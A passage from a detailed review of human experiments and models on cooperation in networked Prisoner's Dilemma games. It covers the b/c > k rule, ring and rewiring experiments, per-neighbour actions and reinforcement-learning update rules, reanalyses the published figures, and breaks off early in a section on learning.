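for small values of β, the strength of selection. The rule therefore predicts the direction of the effect, but it doesn't predict that 80% of people will cooperate, or that cooperation will stay level for 50 rounds.

The threshold also depends on the update rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that b/c must exceed k + 2 if the updating player can keep its own action, with odds that depend on its own earnings. This version is arguably closer to what people do, since they know what they have just earned. Under birth-death updating, where players with higher earnings are more likely to be chosen to pass their action to a random neighbour, no b/c ratio is high enough.

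### Other payoffs and small groups

Many experiments used payoffs that do not fit the gift form of the game. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that under weak selection a single number σ captures the effect of the network, the update rule and the rate of exploration. Cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if

$$\sigma R + S > T + \sigma P$$

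For death-birth updating on a large network, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1). Putting this into the inequality and solving for k gives

$$Q^* = \frac{P+S-R-T}{R+S-P-T} > k$$

In the gift form Q* equals b/c. With the payoffs from Madrid and Aragón (10, 7, 0 and 0) it is −17/−3, or 5.67.

Small groups need a higher ratio. Tarnita and colleagues quote an exact threshold for N players with k neighbours each:

$$\frac{N-2}{N/k-2}$$

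This approaches k as N grows. With four neighbours each, it is 4.04 for 625 players, 5.5 for 24 and 7 for 16. If N is below 2k, the formula gives a negative number and no benefit is large enough. Cooperation needs a larger benefit in a small group because a cooperator's gifts soon reach the players it competes with.

### The two ring experiments

In both experiments, cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour. After each round, everyone saw their neighbours' actions and total earnings.

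For the first experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 109 people at Yale and ran 13 sessions with about eight players each. Everybody had two neighbours, b/c was 6, and the game lasted 50 rounds. The neighbours stayed the same in seven sessions, while in the other six the software shuffled the ring before every round, and the players knew this. Nobody took part in both treatments, so, unlike in Madrid and Aragón, experience with one could not affect behaviour in the other.

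About four-fifths of the players cooperated in the first round in both treatments. Over the 50 rounds, cooperation showed no significant trend with fixed neighbours but fell with shuffled ones. For a session of average size, Rand and colleagues' regression implies that 76% of players cooperated in the second half with fixed neighbours and 58% with shuffled ones (p = 0.039). The difference is also significant in a more convincing test that counts each session as a single data point (p = 0.032).

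The second experiment used 1,163 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Rand and colleagues combined 2, 4 and 6 neighbours with benefits of 20, 40 and 60 points, which gives benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6. Three of the nine combinations meet the condition: two neighbours with b/c of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with b/c of 6. They also ran shuffled controls for these three. Each of the twelve treatments had four sessions, and each session had 24 players on average and lasted 15 rounds. The players did not know how long the game would last.

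The next table compares the fixed rings that met the condition with those that did not. The cooperation figures come from the published regressions and apply to a session of 24 players.

| | b/c > k | b/c ≤ k |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 61% |
| Cooperation in the last round | 53% | 36% |
| Trend in the second half | none (p = 0.84) | falling (p = 0.03) |
| Assortment | 0.14 | −0.01 |
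| Cooperators' earnings minus defectors', per round | −7 points | −43 points |

The difference in the last round is significant (p = 0.002), and it remains significant when each session counts as one observation (p = 0.004). Rings with b/c equal to k were no more cooperative than rings with b/c below k.

Rand and colleagues describe cooperation on the successful rings as high and stable. In the online experiment, it was stable only in the second half. Over all 15 rounds, cooperation on these rings fell significantly, though only about half as fast as on the others. At 53%, it was also lower than in the Yale sessions, where players also had two neighbours but the ratio was generous throughout.

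In the shuffled controls, cooperation kept falling in the second half even though b/c exceeded k, and it ended lower than on the corresponding fixed rings (p = 0.033). The payoffs were the same, so the difference must come from keeping the same neighbours. Rand and colleagues did not run shuffled controls for the combinations that failed the condition, so their data show that a fixed ring helps when b/c exceeds k, but the claim that it makes no difference otherwise relies on older experiments.

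### Is it the condition or just the higher benefit?

On average, the successful rings had a higher b/c than the others, so people might have cooperated more in them simply because cooperating did more good. Rand and colleagues therefore repeated their tests controlling for b/c. The condition still predicted a slower decline in cooperation (p = 0.004), more assortment and a smaller earnings gap between cooperators and defectors (both p < 0.001). Its effect on cooperation in the last round shrank by about a third and was only just significant (p = 0.047). A higher b/c also predicted more cooperation, separately from the condition.

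So the number of neighbours matters as well as the ratio, but the experiment doesn't locate the threshold precisely. The ratio b/c and the number of neighbours k both varied in steps of two, so every ring had a b/c of at most k or at least k + 2. A threshold of k + 1 would therefore separate the successful rings from the others just as well as a threshold of k would.

Cooperation also did not rise with the theoretical advantage, b − ck, among the three successful combinations. This advantage is 40 points for b/c of 6 with two neighbours and 20 points for the other two. In the last round, the ring with the 40-point advantage had the least cooperation of the three, and the ring with four neighbours had the most. With four sessions per treatment, this order could be due to chance.

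### The earlier experiments against the rule

Rand and colleagues then checked whether earlier experiments had met the condition. Besides those in Germany, Madrid and Aragón and the one by Suri and Watts, they looked at experiments by Cassar (2007), by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) and by Wang, Suri and Watts (2012). The last two were mainly about choosing partners, but included networks that stayed fixed.

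| Experiment | b/c or Q* | Neighbours (k) | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | no |
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | 2 | 3.25 on average | no |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | no |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | no, exactly equal |
| Grujić and colleagues (Madrid) | 5.67 | 8 | no |
| Wang, Suri and Watts | 2.2 | 5 | no |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 or 10 | yes with 4 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | yes |
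| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, heterogeneous network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | yes |

Six of the eight experiments never met the condition, so their failure to find a network effect does not contradict the theory. The rule and Q* were both published before most of these experiments, but the researchers generally expected high cooperation because of other simulations. In four of the experiments (Cassar's, Suri and Watts's and the two on choosing partners), people also could not see what their neighbours earned, so Rand and colleagues would not have expected the network to help even with a higher ratio.

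The average number of neighbours is not the right threshold for a heterogeneous network. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, showed that b/c has to exceed the average number of neighbours that a player's neighbours have. This is larger because hubs are neighbours to many players and therefore count many times. If the degrees of neighbouring players are unrelated, the threshold is

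$$\langle k_{nn} \rangle = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages over all players. The stated distribution of links in Aragón gives 14.7/3.17, or 4.6, which is still below 5.67.

Konno adds up earnings over links, whereas the pupils saw their neighbours' earnings per link. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate condition for average earnings, which gives a threshold of about 3.2 for a network of this kind with 604 players. The heterogeneous network meets the condition whether earnings are added or averaged, so an error in the audit cannot explain the low cooperation there.

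This branch of theory never predicted that hubs would help. Konno concludes that death-birth updating makes cooperation hardest on scale-free networks, because ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as they get larger. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) shows that no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough on a star, where everyone is linked only to a single hub. Joining the hubs of many stars, however, lowers the threshold to 1.5. Santos and Pacheco's opposite result for scale-free networks came from strong selection and a different update rule.

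### Exploration as an explanation for the exceptions

Rand and colleagues offer several reasons why two experiments met the condition without finding stable cooperation. Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell players the payoffs, so players had to work them out from each round's results, probably by experimenting. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and their teenage players may also have experimented more than adults would, which breaks up clusters of cooperators.

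Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time on the online rings that met the condition and 14.1% of the time on the other rings. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation at similar rates on both, 17.4% and 15.7%.

To see how much exploration the theory allows, Rand and colleagues turned to the work of Allen and colleagues, whose players choose at random with probability u. A random choice changes a player's action only half the time, so a switching rate of 5.1% corresponds to a u of 0.102. With two neighbours, the condition becomes

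$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{2(1-u)}{1-\sqrt{u(2-u)}}$$

Rand and colleagues give the resulting threshold as 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. (Their formulas give 3.21 and 4.84 at 5.1%. The printed figures correspond to 6%.) All three successful combinations exceed these values, so Rand and colleagues conclude that exploration was rare enough for the theory to hold.

For four neighbours, however, they used the formula for a branching network without loops and assumed that it would be a good approximation. On a ring with four neighbours each, a player's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, and this makes a large difference. The theory can be applied to the ring directly. Write qₙ for the correlation between a player's action and that of whoever one reaches after n random steps along the links, which can include the player itself. The threshold is then

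$$\frac{1-q_2}{q_1-q_3} = \frac{1-0.548}{0.492-0.455} \approx 12$$

for 24 players and a u of 0.102. The numerator reflects the cost of cooperating, compared with rivals two steps away. The denominator shows how much more cooperation a cooperator receives than those rivals do, and on this ring the difference is tiny. For two neighbours, the same calculation gives the published formula's 3.2.

| Threshold for b/c | Two neighbours | Four neighbours |
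|---|---|---|
| Large network, no exploration | 2 | 4 |
| Ring of 24, no exploration | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Large network, player can keep its own action | 4 | 6 |
| Ring of 24, 5.1% exploration | 3.2 | 12 |
| Ratios above k in the experiment | 4 and 6 | 6 |

With exploration taken into account, the theory explains why the rings with two neighbours succeeded, but not those with four, where b/c was only half of what the theory requires. This version of the theory assumes that people explore equally often in both directions, but moves towards cooperation were more than three times as common as moves away from it. If everybody had switched at the measured rates regardless of what their neighbours did, 77% would have ended up cooperating. That could explain the cooperation with four neighbours, but clustering and copying would then have little to do with it.

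Exploration is a strong explanation for the result on the Aragón lattice. The same theory implies that a Q* of 5.67 is enough on a large lattice only if the switching rate stays below about 5%. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' fitted lines put defection at 42% among pupils whose neighbours all cooperated, and cooperation at 35% among those whose neighbours all defected. At such rates the ratio would need to be well above 20.

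But these rates come from the same games whose outcome they are supposed to explain. Whenever cooperation collapses, some people must have stopped cooperating while their neighbours still cooperated, which counts as exploration in the theory. Rand and colleagues suspect that the German students had high rates because they correctly judged that the game was unfavourable to cooperation. If so, exploration depends on the payoffs, and nobody can calculate the threshold before running the experiment. At the 14.1% measured on the unsuccessful rings, the threshold with two neighbours would be 4.7, and a b/c of 4 would no longer be enough.

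### Do people have to imitate for the rule to work?

Dercole and colleagues note that the rule seems to work although its justification does not. Rand and colleagues suggest that people who see their neighbours' earnings might pay attention to those instead of returning their neighbours' cooperation. But they did not test how players decided, and their own data make imitation an unlikely explanation.

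When everyone has the same number of neighbours, cooperators earn more than defectors only if assortment exceeds c/b, which is 0.25 when b/c is 4 and 0.17 when it is 6. Assortment on the successful rings averaged 0.14, so cooperators earned about 7 points a round less than defectors, though the gap is not statistically significant. Someone who regularly copied better-paid players would have had little reason to cooperate. Even at the measured rate of exploration, the theory predicts more clustering than this, with an assortment of roughly 0.5 for two neighbours and 0.3 for four in a group of 24. Fifteen rounds may have been too few for clusters to form fully.

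Rand and colleagues mention another way to arrive at the same threshold. Cooperating costs ck in total, and each cooperating neighbour brings in b. If b/c is above k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to leave a cooperator better off than if everybody had defected. With four neighbours and a benefit of 60 points, a cooperator pays 40 and gets back at least 60 if any neighbour cooperates. With six neighbours the cost is 60, so a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour only breaks even. People who keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it would thus produce stable cooperation on much the same rings, without looking at anyone else's earnings.

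This explanation fits the ring experiments but not the earlier ones in Madrid and Aragón. The payoffs there were 10, 7, 0 and 0, so a cooperator never earned less than the zero points that universal defection brings. People who only wanted to avoid a loss could have cooperated throughout, yet most participants defected. They may have compared their earnings with what they could have earned by defecting, or disliked earning less than their neighbours.

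Direct reciprocity could also explain the cooperation. On a ring with two fixed neighbours, the game is similar to two repeated games between pairs, where people often cooperate for a long time. Rand and colleagues object that cooperation fell on the other fixed rings and in earlier experiments, although people kept their neighbours there too, so repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. But reciprocity should also work better when cooperation is worth more and when each player has fewer neighbours to respond to, the same two factors that make up the rule. When Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed testing their rule on people, they had a non-repeated game in mind, which would have excluded this explanation.

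Dercole and colleagues show that a similar rule can arise without any copying. Their cooperators stop playing with a neighbour who defects and try again a few rounds later. From time to time, players choose between this strategy and permanent defection by predicting their own income over the next few rounds. Cooperation takes over if b/c exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of neighbours. For players who look infinitely far ahead, have one cooperating neighbour and reconsider in 5% of rounds, the condition is approximately

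$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + 0.26\,k$$

or 2.0 with four neighbours. The threshold increases with k as in the original rule, but much more slowly. An experiment with ratios between 2 and 4 and four neighbours could help to tell the two apart, although people cannot leave a defecting neighbour in the standard game.

A more direct test of imitation would repeat the successful ring experiments with neighbours' earnings hidden. Cooperation should fall if people cooperate because they copy successful neighbours, but not if they respond to their neighbours' actions or to their own earnings.

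### Later tests and a prediction for networks with bots

Dercole and colleagues wrote in 2019 that recent experiments meeting the condition had shown more cooperation, as the theory predicts. Besides the ring experiments, the evidence comes mainly from 2018 work by Li and colleagues. Two sets of experiments are little evidence for a general rule, especially since rings and sessions of two dozen people are unlike the large lattices of the original debate.

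The experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts contradicts b/c > k as a rule of thumb. Players had four neighbours and b/c was 5, but cooperation still fell, even when people could see their neighbours' earnings. The result agrees with the exact theory, because each lattice had only 16 players and the threshold for a group of that size is 7. It also counts against the break-even explanation, because one cooperating neighbour more than covered the cost of cooperating, and under that explanation the size of the group should not have mattered.

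Fu and colleagues, whose team includes Christakis from the ring experiments, have since extended the theory to networks that contain bots. Bots occupy a share of the places at random, and the simulated people around them continue to copy one another by death-birth updating. Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing. Tit-for-tat bots pay a cooperator the reward for mutual cooperation and a defector nothing. When b/c is below k, cooperators make up more than half of the simulated people in the long run if the share of bots exceeds

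$$\frac{(c/b)\,k - 1}{k - 1} \quad \text{(tit-for-tat)} \qquad\qquad \frac{(c/b)\,k - 1}{(c/b)(k-1)} \quad \text{(neutral)}$$

With four neighbours and a b/c of 3, as in the German experiment, the threshold is 11% for tit-for-tat bots and 33% for neutral bots. Neutral bots help because they leave each person with fewer human neighbours, which makes cooperation easier.

In simulations with 800 places, four neighbours each and a b/c of 3.5, cooperation was highest when bots filled 40% to 50% of the places. According to the formula Fu and colleagues derive, tit-for-tat bots would raise the average share of cooperators among the simulated people from 42% without bots to about 78% at the peak. Above that share of bots, people are so separated that cooperation can no longer spread from one to another.

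No one has tested these numbers on people. The simulated people choose at random with a probability of 0.0001, while even the players on the successful rings did so at a rate equivalent to about 0.1, a thousand times as high. The predicted peak also comes from simulations in which players copy one another, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that real people may update differently. People who respond to their neighbours' actions might still cooperate more next to a tit-for-tat bot, which rewards cooperation. They would have much less reason to do so next to a neutral bot, so an experiment with neutral bots would test the theory better.

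## Experiments where players choose their partners or treat neighbours differently

On the rings, as in most simulations, players could not change their neighbours and had to choose one action for all of them. Outside the laboratory, people can drop a partner who lets them down, or help one colleague and refuse another. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* calls fixed networks unnatural for humans for this reason. When researchers lifted either restriction, cooperation often stayed high at payoffs that normally make it collapse.

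### What models with changing links predict

Cooperation doesn't need a favourable network when players can cut links, because cooperators can leave defectors and form their own clusters. In models with this option, cooperation survives if players cut links to defectors fast enough compared with how often they change their actions.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that links settle before anyone changes their action, and that links between a cooperator and a defector are r times as common as links between two cooperators. If x is the share of cooperators, they earn more than defectors when

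$$x\,(b-c)(1-r) > r\,c$$

Let r be the chance that a cooperator and a defector are linked, divided by the chance that two cooperators are linked. If nobody cuts links, r is 1 and defectors always earn more than cooperators. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 and 65% cooperators, r has to be below 0.39 for cooperators to earn more. If players change their actions quickly, r stays close to 1, because someone who has just started to defect still has the links of a cooperator.

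The models made conflicting predictions about very fast rewiring. According to Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, some predicted that more frequent rewiring always helps cooperation. Others, including a 2009 model by Fu, Wu and Wang, suggested that too much rewiring harms cooperation, because cooperators who leave defectors immediately have no time to win them over, and defectors get more chances to attach themselves to new cooperators.

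### Slow and fast rewiring

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested the basic prediction online. Groups had about 20 players, and the software created 20% of all possible links at random. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour to give each one 100. This benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 is too low to satisfy the b/c > k rule on the fixed network. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, which gives an average of five rounds.

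One treatment kept neighbours fixed, and another shuffled them as a control. In the other two, the software drew 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and let one randomly chosen member of each pair decide about their link. This player saw what the other had just done and could cut an existing link or create a new one without the other's consent. In a group of 20, each player made about one decision per round at the 10% rate and three at the 30% rate.

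Cooperation declined with fixed neighbours, with shuffled neighbours and with 10% rewiring. With 30% rewiring it stayed high, and in later rounds it was significantly higher than with fixed neighbours or 10% rewiring. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators.

Rand and colleagues concluded that their experiments confirmed the models' predictions. The experiments do support the predicted direction of the effect and the failure of slow rewiring to sustain cooperation. But they tested only two rewiring speeds, which is too few to locate a threshold, and speed in the models is relative to how often players change their actions, which the experimenters did not control.

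The treatments also differed in what players knew. Players who could rewire learned how a stranger had behaved before deciding whether to link to them, while players on the fixed network saw only their neighbours' actions. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* criticises earlier work for not separating the effects of reputation from those of changing links in this way.

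Changing neighbours is not enough by itself to raise cooperation, as the shuffled groups showed. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid with empty places while playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that moving had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edge would not tolerate defectors. A player who moves away from a defector on a grid also moves away from any nearby cooperators, whereas cutting a link affects only one neighbour.

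### Cooperation peaks below the fastest rate

Shirado and colleagues used the same payoffs and the same linking procedure, but tested nine rewiring rates: 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100% of pairs per round. They ran ten sessions at each rate, with 1,529 players in 90 networks, an average of 17 per session. Every session lasted 15 rounds, though the players did not know how many there would be. About 65% of players cooperated in the first round.

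Cooperation held up best at the 70% rate, where it remained fairly steady. It fell visibly at 0, 30 and 100%.

Shirado and colleagues explain the peak in cooperation by how fast players cut and made links. When rewiring was slow, people wanted more neighbours and often accepted defectors. At rewiring rates between 70% and 90%, cooperators cut links to defectors faster than defectors could create new ones. At 100%, cooperators picked up many defecting neighbours in the first rounds and later could not drop them quickly enough, so some gave up and defected too. Players who defected whatever happened, and did not seem to mind losing links, made this worse.

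Some models had predicted the peak and others a steady rise, so the experiment mainly helps to choose between them. Shirado and colleagues put little weight on the figure of 70% and more on the rise and fall. But the fall may depend on the linking procedure, which let defectors link to cooperators without permission. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which both players had to agree to a new link, and cooperation kept rising with the rewiring rate. That experiment had only 108 players, who could take part in several sessions, so experience might also explain the difference.

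At the 30% rewiring rate, cooperation was stable in the first of the two experiments with the same payoffs but fell in the second. The length of the game could be the reason, because a slow decline over 15 rounds is easy to miss in sessions that last five rounds on average. If so, the earlier result shows that rewiring at this rate delays the decline, but not that it prevents it.

The networks also became very dense at every rate above zero. The share of possible links that existed approached 60% to 70%, or about ten neighbours per player in a group of 17. The b/c > k rule would then require a benefit-to-cost ratio of around 10, but the ratio was 2, so the mechanism behind that rule cannot explain why cooperation lasted at the 70% rate.

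### Cooperating to attract partners

Players in both experiments saw their neighbours' actions but not their earnings, so they could not have followed any of the usual update rules. The models therefore predicted the direction of the effect correctly, although their assumption about how players decide was wrong.

Copying successful players would probably not have produced the result anyway. If cooperators always link to one another and cut links to defectors whenever they can, and defectors always link to cooperators, then about half of all cooperator-defector pairs end up linked, because the software chooses at random who decides. This makes r one half, whatever the rewiring rate. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, defectors then earn more unless everyone else cooperates. Real cooperators sometimes kept links to defectors, which would have helped defectors further.

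People who respond to their neighbours' actions can keep cooperation going under the same conditions. The table compares the chance of cooperating in the next round from the curves that Shirado and colleagues fitted to all their sessions with that from the lines for Madrid's second fixed part.

| Share of neighbours who cooperated | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, after cooperating | 38% | 69% | 100% |
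| Madrid, after defecting | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Shirado and colleagues, after cooperating | 11% | 60% | 95% |
| Shirado and colleagues, after defecting | 10% | 29% | 59% |

If cooperators and defectors had equally cooperative neighbours, these curves imply that cooperation would fall from 65% to 62% in the next round and keep falling. If r is instead one half, and pairs of defectors are also linked half the time, cooperators' neighbourhoods are 79% cooperative, defectors' are 65% cooperative, and cooperation rises to 69%. Cutting links therefore helps mainly by protecting conditional cooperators from neighbours who would lead them to stop cooperating. This calculation does not explain the decline at the 100% rate, which still has to be explained by how fast players cut links compared with how fast they make them.

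The last row is very different from the moody pattern, in which defectors were no more likely to return to cooperation when their neighbours cooperated. Hidden earnings are one possible explanation, since a defector who can't see that cooperators earn less has less reason to keep defecting. But Grujić and Lenaerts found the moody pattern with earnings hidden, so hidden earnings can't fully explain the difference. When links change, who is linked to whom also depends on earlier behaviour, so the curves may partly reflect differences between people.

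Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, reanalysed the 2011 experiment and suggested another motive for cooperating. Someone surrounded by defectors may still cooperate to attract better partners. If so, players' choices should depend less on their current neighbours when links change quickly. They concluded that defection spread between neighbours in the fast treatment but cooperation did not, because players were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did.

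However, defectors in the fast treatment can have been indifferent to their neighbours' cooperation for only part of the game. Over the whole game, their odds of switching to cooperation were about 4.4 times as high when all their neighbours had cooperated as when none had, compared with 2.2 times on the fixed network. Jordan and colleagues had predicted the indifference for the early rounds, when players were forming many new links. By the fifth round, players were cutting links about as often as they made them, and there was less to gain from a good reputation.

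The incentives support their idea. At the 30% rate, each neighbour had a 15% chance per round of deciding whether to keep the link. With an 80% chance of another round each time, a player who starts defecting against neighbours who cooperate until they can leave collects about 312 points per original link over the rest of the game. A cooperator with cooperative neighbours collects 250. The threat of losing neighbours is therefore too weak at this rate to make cooperation worthwhile.

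New partners could make up the difference. At the start, each player had three or four neighbours and about 15 strangers in the group. On average, one neighbour got the chance to leave every two rounds, while about two strangers got the chance to join every round, so a player who looks ahead would care most about the strangers. However, Shirado and colleagues found that people often linked to defectors early on, which reduces the advantage of cooperating.

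A simulated player that updates its strategy using only the last round's earnings may gain partners after cooperating, but it never cooperates in order to gain them. It is uncertain whether people do, because Jordan and colleagues inferred the motive from behaviour and did not test it directly. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, point out that earlier results fit two explanations. Selfish people may cooperate strategically to attract and keep partners, or people who already care about others may attract and keep one another. To separate these explanations, they classified people beforehand as egoistic or prosocial and placed them in networks of one type or in mixed networks.

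### A separate action for each neighbour

In experiments where links can change, players usually must still take the same action towards all their neighbours, as in the six-player games described in *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025). In *The concomitance of prosociality and social networking agency* (2023), Jia, Romić and colleagues instead kept the links fixed and let some players choose a separate action for each neighbour. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Social networking agency and prosociality are inextricably linked in economic games*.

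The players were students at seven Chinese universities. In 15 sessions, 735 of them played the Prisoner's Dilemma, each session on a seven-by-seven lattice where every player had four neighbours. The game lasted 50 rounds, a number the players did not know in advance. The payoffs in tokens were T = 6, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −2, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 3, below the number of neighbours. "Constrained" players chose one action for all their neighbours, while "free" players could cooperate with some and defect against others. Free players made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a session, with three sessions at each level. All players could see which type their neighbours were.

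When all players were constrained, cooperation began at about 40% and declined, as in earlier experiments. Romić's university reports an overall level of 14% (Kobe University, 2025). When all players were free, cooperation was 73% in the first round and averaged about 81% over the game.

Cooperation in the mixed groups rose with the share of free players. The regressions that Jia and colleagues fitted to its course imply the following levels halfway through the game:

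| Share of free players | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation implied by the regressions | 13% | 33% | 41% | 82% |

If constrained players always cooperated 14% of the time and free players 81%, groups with 25% and 50% free players would cooperate 31% and 48% of the time. The figures implied by the regressions are not far from these, so there is little sign that a minority of free players made constrained players much more cooperative. (The regression for 75% free players does not settle at any level.)

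Separate actions make direct reciprocity possible between two neighbours. A player who can choose an action for each neighbour can defect against one defector and keep cooperating with the others. If players must treat all neighbours alike, punishing one defector also costs each cooperating neighbour 6 tokens, and those neighbours may defect in return.

Free players can treat each neighbour differently, so for them the lattice is a set of separate repeated games between pairs. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 extra tokens once, but if the neighbour responds by defecting, the player loses 4 tokens in every later round in which the two would have cooperated. People can therefore sustain cooperation without clusters or successful neighbours to copy, as long as they expect to meet the same person again.

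Many players seem to have expected this from the start. The gap between 40% and 73% in the first round cannot come from imitation or from responses to neighbours, because nobody had yet seen anyone play. Simulations usually assume a starting share of cooperators, often one half, so they don't predict such a gap.

Earlier simulations did not reliably predict what happens when players are free to choose a separate action for each neighbour. Jia and colleagues cite some, including one from 2020 by several members of their team, in which cooperation was highest when only some players had this freedom. They cite others in which free players could harm cooperation on heterogeneous networks. In the experiment, cooperation was highest when everyone was free. The theory of repeated two-player games, which ignores the network, would have predicted this result better.

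Jia and colleagues also built a simulation that came close to the observed levels of cooperation. Its free players respond only to what each neighbour last did to them. Its constrained players respond to their own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours, as in the moody pattern. However, as in Madrid, the researchers estimated the response probabilities from the same sessions that the simulation reproduces, so the match does not show that the model could have predicted those levels.

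Under this model, free players cannot be following strict tit-for-tat, in which a player repeats whatever the neighbour did last, because cooperation would then have stayed at its first-round level of 73%. For cooperation to settle at 81%, players must be about 4.3 times as likely to cooperate after a neighbour defects as they are to defect after a neighbour cooperates. A simulation needs this degree of forgiveness to reproduce the 81% level, and so far that figure has to come from an experiment.

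Jia and colleagues conclude that much of the literature underestimates how cooperative people are in real networks. Whether it does depends on whether people can choose whom to help. Somebody who lends money can choose, but somebody who cleans a shared kitchen helps everyone who uses it. Rand and colleagues had deliberately studied the second kind of situation, with actions that benefit all neighbours equally. A simulation in which each player acts the same way towards all neighbours may describe kitchen cleaning well, but it cannot be expected to predict how people lend money.

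## Update rules built to reproduce human play

Simulations built on measured response probabilities, such as the one by Jia and colleagues, do not explain why people respond as they do. Other researchers have looked for the reasons by replacing imitation with rules that make simulated players learn from their own earnings, conform to a norm, act on feelings or plan ahead.

### Moody players who learn from their own earnings

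*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) starts with players who already follow the moody pattern. Each player cooperates with probability q after defecting and r + px after cooperating, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated. The 1,000 players begin with random values of p, q and r and can change them after every round. Each has about 10 neighbours, on a lattice, on a scale-free network or in a population where neighbours constantly change. The payoffs are T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5.

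Cimini and Sánchez compared seven rules for changing the three numbers. Four were the usual payoff-copying rules: imitate-the-best, proportional imitation, the Fermi rule and a form of death-birth updating. The fifth was the voter model, in which players copy a random neighbour regardless of what that neighbour earned. The sixth was a gradual form of best reply, and the seventh was reinforcement learning, which uses only a player's own actions and earnings.

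A learning player has an aspiration level A, the amount per neighbour that it considers satisfactory. After each round it compares its earnings with A to get a stimulus:

$$s = \frac{\pi/k - A}{\max(|T-A|,\,|R-A|,\,|P-A|,\,|S-A|)}$$

The denominator keeps s between −1 and 1. A positive stimulus makes the player more likely to repeat its action, and a negative one makes it less likely to. For a player who had defected in the round before, the new value of q is

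| | Satisfied (s > 0) | Dissatisfied (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| It has just cooperated | q + λs(1 − q) | q + λsq |
| It has just defected | q − λsq | q − λs(1 − q) |

where λ is the speed of learning. If the player had cooperated in the round before, p and r change by the same formulas instead.

Suppose that A is 0.5, λ is 0.1 and q is 0.30, and that four of the player's ten neighbours cooperate. If the player cooperates too, it earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 per neighbour. The stimulus is −0.4, and q falls to 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.288. If it defects, it earns 0.6 per neighbour and is slightly satisfied, so q falls to 0.297. But if the player and all its neighbours defect, the player earns nothing. The stimulus is then −0.5, and q rises to 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.335. Players' dissatisfaction with mutual defection therefore keeps cooperation from dying out.

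When A was halfway between P and R, cooperation settled at about 30% on all three networks. The values of q, p and r also clustered around the same averages whatever their starting values.

The payoff-copying rules failed on both counts. Copying can spread an existing set of numbers but never creates a new one, so usually a single set survived each run, and a different one the next time. The level of cooperation also depended on the network. Under proportional imitation, cooperators survived around the hubs of the scale-free network. Under death-birth updating and imitate-the-best they survived on lattices as well. When neighbours kept changing, the population often ended in full defection. Learners avoid all this because they never look at what anyone else earns. (Best reply ignores others' earnings too, but it led to full defection everywhere.)

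The 30% cooperation level depends on the aspiration level A, which nobody had measured in the experiments. When A was between R and T, cooperation rose to around 50%. When A was below P, players were content with mutual defection, and cooperation survived only on fixed networks. The best argument for an intermediate value is that when players' aspirations followed their recent earnings, those aspirations settled between P and R, with cooperation at about 20%.

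Cimini and Sánchez consider the learned values of q, p and r compatible with the human averages, which seems generous. The rule changes p and r by the same formula, so any difference between them shrinks with every update until they are equal. Once they are equal, a learner who has just cooperated is exactly twice as likely to cooperate again when all its neighbours cooperated as when none did. In the lines fitted to the human data, this ratio is 2.6 for Madrid's second fixed part and about 1.3 for the pupils on the Aragón lattice.

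The simulated players also end up barely moody. By a rough calculation, when 30% of their neighbours cooperate, simulated players cooperate 33% of the time after cooperating and 29% after defecting, a gap of 4 percentage points. In Madrid the gap was about 30 points in the first fixed part and nearly 50 in the second. The model therefore roughly reproduces the level of cooperation and the absence of a network effect, but not the individual decisions it started from.

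### How learning can look like a response to neighbours

In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) gave each player a single probability of cooperating, which changes with the player's satisfaction. They did not build in the moody pattern. The players' choices look like responses to what their neighbours did, although the players have no information about it.

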